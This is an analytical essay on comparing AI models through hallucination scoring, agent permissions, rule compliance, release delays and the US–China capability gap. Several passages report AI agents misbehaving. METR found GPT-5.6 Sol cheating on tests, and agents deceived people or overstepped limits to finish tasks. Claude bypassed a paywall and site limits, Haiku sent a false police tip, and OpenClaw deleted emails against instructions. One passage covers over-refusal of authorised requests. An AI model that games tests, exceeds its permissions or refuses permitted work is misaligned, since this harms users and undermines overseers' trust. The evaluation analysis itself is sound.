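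The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of nearly 60 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4 percent. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8 percent, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows a lot.

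Fable 5.2's three highest effort settings hold the top three places, and the lowest of them scores 64 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy at the setting with the 4 percent rate must therefore be at most about 66 percent. To match Fable 5.2's accuracy, it would have to be right on at least 40 percent of the questions it didn't answer. That seems unlikely, since it abstained on those questions, so Fable 5.2's lead in knowledge is probably real.

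Carbon could still be the better choice where errors have serious consequences. With an error penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while Carbon would score 32 even if its accuracy were only 50 percent. Fable 5.2 might abstain more, and so score much better, if its instructions stated the penalty.

### A side effect in the overall ranking

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also counts the test towards its overall Intelligence Index, which brings some penalty for errors into a mainstream ranking. It gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100 percent, a weight of 5 percent.

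If accuracy and hallucination rate enter the index as plain percentages, a correct answer can slightly lower a model's score. For example, a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, close to Fable 5.2's results, gets 10.04 points from the two components. If it answers one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate rises from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20, and the components' contribution falls to 10.00. Subtracting a fixed amount for each wrong answer, as the benchmark's own index does, avoids this problem.

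### Evidence from examinations

Examiners faced the same problem with students long before language models. Under formula scoring, a student's mark on a multiple-choice test with k options per question is

right − wrong / (k − 1)

On a question with five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on 100 questions can expect to get 20 right and 80 wrong, for a mark of zero. The penalty is t / (1 − t), where t is one fifth, the chance of guessing correctly. Kalai and colleagues list several examinations that use or have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance examination and earlier versions of the American SAT.

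Formula scoring removes the average gain from blind guessing, but many guesses aren't blind. A student who can rule out two of five options has a one-in-three chance of being right, and gains a sixth of a point on average by answering. A cautious student who skips 30 such questions scores about five points lower than an equally knowledgeable classmate who answers them.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave people practice questions from American subject examinations. When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

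Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found a similar effect in a high-stakes test, Chile's national university entrance examination. Removing the penalty for wrong answers reduced the gender gap in skipped questions by 70 percent and narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates. Part of the earlier gap in scores had therefore come from differences in willingness to guess.

These students knew the penalty and still responded to it differently. Stating a threshold in a benchmark's instructions may likewise leave some models answering too rarely and others too often. The psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) separated knowledge from willingness to answer by having people answer every question and rate their confidence, then choose which answers to submit for payment. An evaluator could do the same with language models by recording an answer and a confidence level for every question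 before allowing them to abstain. The evaluator could then use the first-stage answers and confidence levels to compare the models' knowledge and plot their risk-coverage curves, and use the second-stage choices to find each model's threshold for answering.

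## Agents and product demonstrations with fewer checks

An AI agent's permissions determine what it may do alone and how often it has to stop and ask its user. A developer, user or employer can require approval before purchases or file changes, block websites, restrict network access or set a time limit. Any of these can keep an agent from finishing a task it would otherwise have completed.

### One task with and without approvals

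Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order 40 chairs for at most $800 and record the order in a shared budget file. The chairs cost $780, but a $50 delivery fee appears at checkout. The table shows how the same agent acts under two settings.

| Step | No approvals | Approval before purchases and file changes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Check out | Pays $830 after 1 minute | Asks, waits 15 minutes, switches to free delivery as told, then pays $780 after 1 minute |
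| Update the budget file | Overwrites a colleague's entry after 1 minute | Shows the change, waits 5 minutes for a correction, then saves it after 1 minute |
| Result | Chairs ordered in 8 minutes, $30 over the limit, one entry lost | Chairs ordered in 28 minutes, within the limit, nothing lost |

Both runs pass if the test only checks whether the task was completed. If the test adds a 20-minute time limit, the run with approvals fails and the agent seems unable to order chairs. If the test enforces the spending limit instead, only the run with approvals passes.

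Approvals reduce harm only if the user reads the questions. A user who clicks "yes" every time also pays $830, and the agent takes longer to order the chairs.

Wajo AI made this comparison on a larger scale with its personal assistant, Fo. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested Fo with and without its guardrails, which can hold a message until the user approves it or remove private details from it. Fo worked in a simulated world of businesses and acquaintances, with a simulated user to answer its questions. Some tasks were traps, where an action might seem welcome but the user hadn't agreed to it. Each trap had a matching control in which the action was right.

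| Measure | Guardrails off | Guardrails on |
|---|---|---|
| Errands completed | 70% | 71% |
| Trap runs with a violation | 12% | 6% |
| Clear harms, after researchers read the flagged runs | 5 | 0 |
| Controls passed | 93% | 91% |
| User's replies per trap run | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The guardrails halved Fo's violations with no visible drop in completed errands. They required only one extra reply from the user in 20 trap runs. If a user takes an hour to reply, that adds an average of 3 minutes per run, although all of Fo's questions together add about 49 minutes. Wajo designed both the product and the test, so Fo's lead over other assistants needs outside confirmation. The comparison of Fo with and without the guardrails is more reliable because the model, tools and tasks were the same.

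### Restricted networks and files

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of security restrictions by running 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the open setting, agents had administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. In the strictest setting, they ran as ordinary users who could reach only approved websites and write only to certain folders. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them when an action failed.

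The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded for six of the agents. Fable 5 had its usual fallback to Opus 4.8.

| Model | Open setting | Strictest setting | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 74.2 | 9.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 74.9 | 7.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 53.9 | 18.0 |

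The ranking barely changes when every agent has the same permissions. Grok 4.5 overtakes Sol by 0.7 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest rules, and on the other 82 the two models tied at 79.3 percent.

Unequal permissions can reverse a lead. Fable 5 scores 7 points higher than Luna when both are unrestricted and 14 points higher when both are restricted, but an unrestricted Luna scores 4 points higher than Fable 5 in the strictest setting.

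The effect of restrictions also depends on time limits and budgets. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent, while the share that stopped early hardly changed. The agents kept looking for another permitted route, and their successful runs took 13 percent longer than in the open setting. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points, but its cost per task rose by 167 percent, so a tight budget would probably have lowered its score more than its rivals' scores.

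### Completion under policy

The operating system enforced the limits in that experiment, but many workplace rules exist only as instructions. An agent can sometimes finish a task by ignoring them, and a test that checks only the final result then rewards it for breaking the rules.

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed a stricter score called completion under policy, or CuP. For T tasks,

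CuP = (1 / T) × Σ CₜNₜ

Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise. Nₜ is 1 if the agent breaks no rules during the task and 0 otherwise. An agent gets no credit if it deletes the right customer record without asking for the required confirmation, or if it asks but then fails to delete the record.

Three agents, all based on GPT-4o, attempted 375 office tasks with rules about consent, access and invented data. On average, they completed 24.3 percent of the tasks but only 15.0 percent without breaking a rule, a measure called CuP, so they broke a rule in about 38 percent of the tasks they completed. CuP was 18.2 percent on tasks with one rule and 7.1 percent on those with the most rules.

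The ranking of the three agents stayed the same. AgentWorkflowMemory's completion rate fell from 34 to 20 percent, WorkArena-Legacy's from 26 to 15, and WebVoyager's from 12.8 to 10.3. WebVoyager lost the smallest share of its completions, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply. A low violation count can therefore result from low capability rather than caution.

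The ranking of two agents changes when the one that completes more tasks breaks rules in enough of them. If agent A completes 60 percent of tasks and breaks a rule in 30 percent of those, its CuP is 42 percent. If agent B completes 50 percent and breaks a rule in 10 percent of those, its CuP is 45 percent, which puts it ahead of A.

CuP measures how often an agent completed tasks within the rules, which can understate how often it could have. An agent that skipped a confirmation might have finished just as well if it had asked. If we count every unfinished task as a failure, the three agents' average ability to work within the rules is between 15.0 and 24.3 percent. CuP also leaves out time spent waiting for approval, because the benchmark's simulated user approves requests automatically.

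### Newer models and their rankings

Tests of newer models still find large gaps between completing a task and completing it within the rules. *OSGuard* (2026) added hazards to desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. The model still reached the goal in every run but broke a safety rule in 37.8 percent of them. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 43.6 percent of tasks but followed every instruction on only 19.0 percent.

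These gaps don't necessarily change the ranking, because stronger models also tend to follow more of the rules. *ANCHOR* found a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 between completion and compliance, where 1 means an identical order. *BizAgentBench* (2026) requires an agent to reach the goal, follow the required process and leave protected data alone. Claude Opus 5 led with 64.0 percent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.3 percent. Opus 5 violated a process or protection requirement in 4 percent of its runs, compared with 83 percent for the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

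Rule-breaking may also be a minor cause of failure. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test using customer records, agents obeyed every explicit prohibition in 91.2 percent of the trials that had any. About three-quarters of the failures in those trials came from missing or incorrect work with no violation. Differences in violations would explain little of one agent's lead over another on such a test.

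Counting safety can still change the order of the top models. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, when safety was included, although at least one other model completed more tasks.

The definition of a violation can matter just as much. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) gave agents workplace requests, some authorised and some not. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had the lowest overall rates of unauthorised action, at 7.7 and 10.5 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Carbon read protected records in about 34 percent of unauthorised cases but never went on to do anything worse. The two Gemini models therefore look less safe than Astra and Sol if reading a protected record counts as a violation, but safer if it doesn't.

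Settings that encourage an agent to keep going can also make the same model break rules more often. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on tasks they could not complete without violating a documented rule. Adding software that pushed the agents to persist raised the violation rate from 38.9 to 68.8 percent across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1 percent for a commercial one. The rate fell when a user asked questions during the task, but not when the user stayed quiet.

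If an instruction doesn't make clear which branch of a software project to delete, an agent that declines to guess has often done the safe thing, but a completion score would count this as a failure. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) therefore reports inaction separately.

### Success by forbidden shortcuts

An agent can also break the rules of the test. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy, such as extracting a hidden answer, instead of solving the task as intended.

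The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares these figures with Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's horizon is shorter if cheating counts as failure and much longer if it counts as success. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

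METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring delivered performance, because a customer who asked for working software didn't get it. It may be too strict as a measure of underlying capability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success is too lenient, because it credits the model with work it never did. Excluding the cheating runs is like scoring a test only on the questions answered, and in this case it removed all the data on several informative long tasks.

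METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Repairing the flawed tasks and rerunning them would give better evidence than choosing among the three rules. Every model would need the same instructions, because METR thinks the exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

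More than one model has this problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished.

Similar behaviour has affected real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or worked around a limit on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

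Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes one such case, in which Claude obtained vote counts that are normally sold for a fee. A test that checked only whether the counts were correct would have recorded a success. A more cautious agent would have reported that the data cost money, and the same test would have given it a zero.

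Incomplete instructions make such runs harder to score. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logins and purchases but didn't mention submitting forms. An evaluator who checked the run only against the written rules could have missed the false tip, which was its most serious error.

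*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's results on web tasks run without live access are no longer directly comparable with a rival's results on the open internet.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed set of tasks, a launch video usually shows a few successful runs that the seller has picked. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so its video can look as good as one from an agent that almost never fails. On *BizAgentBench*, GPT-6 Sol met the full standard in 61.3 percent of runs, but its score fell to 40.0 percent when each task required three successes in a row.

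A demonstration video may omit human help, the permission settings and any requests the product refused. A viewer watching an agent book a flight can't tell whether its owner approved the payment in advance, or whether it would also have booked a more expensive flight.

The company 1X put a household robot called NEO on sale in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal watched a demonstration of it doing chores and reported that a person had controlled it remotely throughout. The demonstration showed that the robot's body could do the chores, but gave no evidence that its AI could do them alone.

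xAI's Grok drew attention for a different reason. In August 2025, the company launched an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Around the following New Year, users of the social network X had Grok make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, which rival products were designed to refuse. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026 after a public outcry and investigations by regulators. Grok really could make these images, but that doesn't show that its technology was better at editing photographs. To compare that skill, a tester could ask each product to make the same harmless change, such as altering the colour of a coat.

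OpenClaw, a permissive agent, became popular in January 2026 as an assistant that could read its owner's messages, run commands and act with few interruptions. OpenAI's Operator, released a year earlier, asked for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email, and declined some sensitive tasks such as bank transfers. A video of OpenClaw working through an inbox alone would look more impressive than one of Operator pausing for confirmation.

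In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting emails from a real inbox despite an instruction to ask first. It had behaved well on a smaller test inbox. In the test by Olieslagers and colleagues, OpenClaw broke more rules than Fo and completed 42 percent of the errands given to both, compared with Fo's 71 percent. Part of this gap is due to OpenClaw having fewer tools. Still, the result does not support assuming that an agent with fewer checks must be more capable.

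Staging and permissiveness can both make a product look better, but they call for different corrections. A customer who repeats a staged task under the same settings won't reliably get the same result, because the video left out failed attempts or a human operator. Correcting for this means counting the failures and the help. If the product is permissive, the customer may well get the result, along with the risk, so a fair comparison gives the rival product the same permissions. Some demonstrations, including driving videos, need both corrections.

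### Making demonstrations comparable

A company could make its demonstration much easier to compare by publishing:

- the number of attempts, and how it chose the one in the video
- the unedited running time, including waits for approval
- everything people did to help, such as preparing files, correcting errors or taking control
- the permissions, including spending limits, accessible accounts and websites, and actions that needed approval
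- the requests that the product refused or a safeguard blocked
- any rule the agent broke and any change it made beyond the task

A log of the whole run would cover most of this. A rival could then repeat the task with the same permissions and time limit, using copies of the accounts and files so that mistakes do no harm.

Supporters of permissive products can fairly reply that needless approval steps are a weakness. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, GPT-6.2 Sol refused or deferred 45.2 percent of the requests it was authorised to carry out. *OSGuard*'s guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success but stopped another run that had been going well, so the rate of safe success stayed at 62.2 percent. In most of the messages it changed, Fo's privacy guardrail removed a detail the user had asked to share.

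A user can switch off an approval step that the developer has attached to every purchase, so its delays are weak evidence about the underlying model. But an agent that can't tell when it already has permission has poor judgement, and giving both agents the same settings won't remove that difference. On the control tasks, where the answer was always yes, Fo needed 0.42 replies per run and GPT-5.6 Sol with basic instructions needed 0.06. Sol asked fewer questions but did more harm, breaking a rule in 28 percent of its trap runs compared with 6 percent for Fo. If two agents break equally few rules, the one that asks fewer needless questions is better.

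## Release delays, restricted access and press coverage

Most rankings include a model from the day its developer releases it, but the model's capabilities exist by the end of training, and often earlier, in unfinished versions that the developer saves and tests. Release lag is the time between the end of training and release. A developer may spend it testing for dangers, building safeguards, finding enough computers to serve customers or waiting for a better moment to launch.

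Suppose developer A finishes training a model on 1 March, and developer B finishes an equally good one on 1 June. A is three months ahead. But A holds its model back for five months and releases it on 1 August, while B releases after one month, on 1 July. Anyone who goes by release dates will put A a month behind:

apparent lead = lead in training − (A's release lag − B's release lag) = 3 − (5 − 1) = −1 month

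The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, A's four extra months would put it 4.7 points lower in a comparison of released models, which is more than the 3.2 points between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

Adding back the whole lag can overcorrect, because developers often keep improving a model after its main training run ends, and the launched version may be better as a result. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview after publishing its first test results.

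### Models held back before 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious uses such as spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. By August, researchers at Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the full-size model. A list of downloadable models from that September would have ranked the copy above everything OpenAI had released. Specialists could avoid concluding that the Brown researchers were ahead of OpenAI, because OpenAI had published GPT-2's test results when it announced the model.

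Outsiders had much less evidence about Anthropic's first Claude. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had prioritized safety research over a public launch. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The release came nearly a year after training, and for most of that time a ranking of public chatbots would have left Anthropic out. We still can't say how Claude compared with ChatGPT in November 2022, because the version customers received may have had months of further work.

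### Had Google fallen behind?

Google presented LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021. It had opened only limited demonstrations of LaMDA to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks the New York Times reported a "code red" among Google's managers, and the view spread that Google had fallen behind. That view combines claims about caution, product skill and model quality, and the evidence for each differs.

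Caution explains part of Google's delay in releasing a chatbot. Google had a conversational model 18 months before ChatGPT came out but chose not to make it a general product. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers carried more reputational risk for Google than for a small start-up, so Google was moving more conservatively.

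Google's product work was weak too. It announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 with an example that contained a factual error about a telescope. In March it opened Bard to the public, running on a lightweight version of LaMDA. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared Bard to a tuned-up Honda Civic in a race against more powerful cars, and promised to move it to a stronger model that Google already had. Bard's poor reception therefore came from Google's choice of model as well as the limits of its technology.

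For model quality, we can compare published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects.

| Model | MMLU score | Status when ChatGPT launched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 70.0 | Released, and the basis of ChatGPT |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | 75.2 | Described in a paper but not released |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4 | Trained by August 2022 but not released |

Google's score comes from a more generous set-up, which took a vote among several sampled answers. Even so, Google's best published model was probably about as good as the one behind ChatGPT, at least on exam questions. But OpenAI also had GPT-4, which scored 11 points higher than Google's model and wasn't released until March 2023. So the newspapers were probably right that OpenAI led, although ChatGPT's success was poor evidence for it.

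MMLU doesn't measure conversation, where OpenAI's training on human feedback may have given ChatGPT an advantage that a multiple-choice test would miss.

### Mythos and Fable in 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and restricted access to roughly 50 organisations, as The Decoder reported. For the next two months, rankings of public models understated what Anthropic could do.

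Epoch AI's table has no entry for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. By the table's scores, Anthropic's best model on 8 June was Opus 4.8, with 157.7 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. At the usual pace, that four-point deficit is more than three months of progress. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 162.5 and took the lead. Anthropic already had part of this gain of almost five points in Mythos Preview.

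A government test shows roughly how much difference Mythos Preview would have made. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on nine benchmarks. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on three, and Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on five. Several of these differences are too small to mean much. But on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, Opus 4.8 trailed GPT-5.5 by 17 points and Mythos Preview led it by two. On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser software, Opus 4.8 trailed GPT-5.5 by under three points and Mythos Preview led it by more than 16.

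We can't correct the ranking by adjusting only for Anthropic's release delay. Interconnects put the delay for Fable 5 at more than two months, counting from the first launch of Mythos, and called this an imperfect measure. OpenAI must also have held GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it on 23 April. If both companies waited two months, ordering the models by release date gives the same result as ordering them by training date.

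A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its capability. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

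Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company restored access on 1 July.

A ranking of available models based on Epoch AI's scores would have put Fable 5 first on 11 June, GPT-5.5 Pro first on 13 June, and Fable 5 first again in July, although neither model's score had changed. Fable 5's lead was also small, at 0.8 points, and its 90 percent interval (159.3 to 165.8) covers most of GPT-5.5 Pro's (159.0 to 164.9).

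### Delaying a release and delaying training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

A pause on releases doesn't change a company's capability but increases its release lag, so rankings will understate that capability more. A delay in training postpones the capability itself, so analysts shouldn't adjust a comparison for the weeks a launch slipped because of late training.

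A six-week delay in training doesn't necessarily put a company six weeks behind. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and what its researchers learn from them can improve the delayed model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate doesn't cover Anthropic's place in a ranking, so the launch could still slip by the full six weeks. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, twice Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro.

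### What outsiders know about internal models

If every developer's internal models were about equally far ahead of its public ones, release dates would still rank the developers correctly. Outsiders can rarely check whether the gaps are similar. Early in 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risk of AI agents escaping human control.

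METR found that internal agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents. METR's summary covers the four companies together and doesn't rank them or compare their internal models with their public ones. It therefore doesn't support claims that the companies are hiding enormous leads, or that their public models are nearly as capable as their internal ones.

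An evaluator with this kind of access could answer the question without revealing secrets by running each company's best internal model and best public model on the same tasks and publishing only the difference. The result would need a date, because an internal lead shrinks when a model is released and grows again as training continues.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The same problems affect estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. Governments use these estimates in decisions about chip exports and safety rules. The usual method is to find the earliest American model that was as capable as a new Chinese one and count the months between their releases.

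Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

That six-month disagreement comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks and has little to do with caution. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its set in advance and included tests that are not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and the model may then do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

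The estimates for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, also depend on the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides two of them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The estimate in the Epoch AI row comes from applying the method above to Epoch AI's published scores.

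| Source and subject | American models at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 (April and May 2026) | 1 to 2 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| UK AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 |
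| Epoch AI, overall | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 |

The independent estimates range from four to seven months, partly because of real differences between subjects. UK AISI puts less weight on its simulated attacks because it has fewer of them.

### Which versions the estimates compare

In its May study, CAISI compared publicly released models. Its July study of GLM-5.2 added Mythos Preview, which few people could use. The next table shows the effect of including it on six of the nine tests, in percent. The middle column gives the higher of Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's scores.

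| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best public American model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Adding the restricted model, Mythos Preview, raises the gap on ExploitBench from 19 to 36 points and changes the gaps on the other benchmarks by less than four points. But it doesn't directly affect the estimate that GLM-5.2 was six months behind, because that estimate depends on when an American company first reached GLM-5.2's level. GPT-5.2 had done so in December, long before Mythos Preview appeared. Models that the leading companies are holding back now therefore affect a gap in months less than a gap in points.

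The monthly figure is limited because it describes only past progress. UK AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview arrives in December 2026, the gap for that level of skill will be eight months, even though the measured gap in June was four.

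The estimated lead also depends on whether Pro versions of American models are counted. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses extra computing power on each answer and which OpenAI released four and a half months earlier. If Pro versions are excluded, the first was GPT-5.5, released less than three months before Kimi K3. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score matters just as much. Kimi K3 was about seven months behind if its true score is at the bottom of its 90 percent interval, and less than three months behind if it is at the top.

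Comparisons of open and closed models are often mistaken for comparisons of countries. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. This comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, and it would include an American open-weight model if one were in the lead. Eight points is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Readers who see only the four-month figure will get a different impression from those who see only the comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

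### Refusals, release lag and distillation

Refusals probably have little effect on the government estimates of cybersecurity skill. CAISI ran its capability tests on the three American models without the classifiers and similar filters that normally surround them, but left in place the refusals each model had learned in training. It ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own computers, where no outside filter applied. UK AISI got past occasional refusals from V4 Pro by retrying the tasks.

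With the public safeguards on, the American scores for building attacks would fall and the Chinese models would seem to be catching up. In a separate test with those safeguards on, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit tasks. Comparing released products on building attacks would therefore partly measure which country's developers block more. In biology, the bias could go either way. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the protein-design requests from Weidener and colleagues.

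Release lag affects every estimate that uses release dates:

gap in training dates = gap in release dates + American release lag − Chinese release lag

Suppose a Chinese model is released seven months after its American equivalent. If the American company held its model for three months after training and the Chinese company held its model for one, the Chinese model finished training nine months after the American one. The correction would go the other way if Chinese companies waited longer than American ones. For most models neither delay is public, so the size of the correction is a guess. The restriction on Mythos suggests that the correction has recently grown for at least one American company.

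Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the gap depend partly on American release decisions, because a company can't distill a model it has no access to. If a Chinese developer always needs five months to catch up with a released model, an American developer that delays its release by four months also delays the copy by four. The gap between release dates stays at five months, while the gap between training dates grows to nine.

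There is little evidence of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Interconnects found Anthropic's account of it too opaque to be fully believable, and interpreted the safeguards on Fable 5 partly as an attempt to protect the company's lead. If that is right, some measures that Anthropic presents as safeguards are better understood as competitive measures.

Distillation could also make a model's strengths uneven. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*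 suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

Moonshot AI's model may lag in cybersecurity because public American models block requests to build attacks, leaving few good answers to copy through distillation. Safeguards would then widen the real gap, not just hide part of it. But Moonshot AI may simply have put less effort into cybersecurity. Testing the model on difficult tasks that no classifier blocks would help to tell these explanations apart, because distillation should help it more on those tasks.

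### From launches to headlines

News reports usually reduce these findings to a single gap. The following examples, all from 2026, can't show how common this is.

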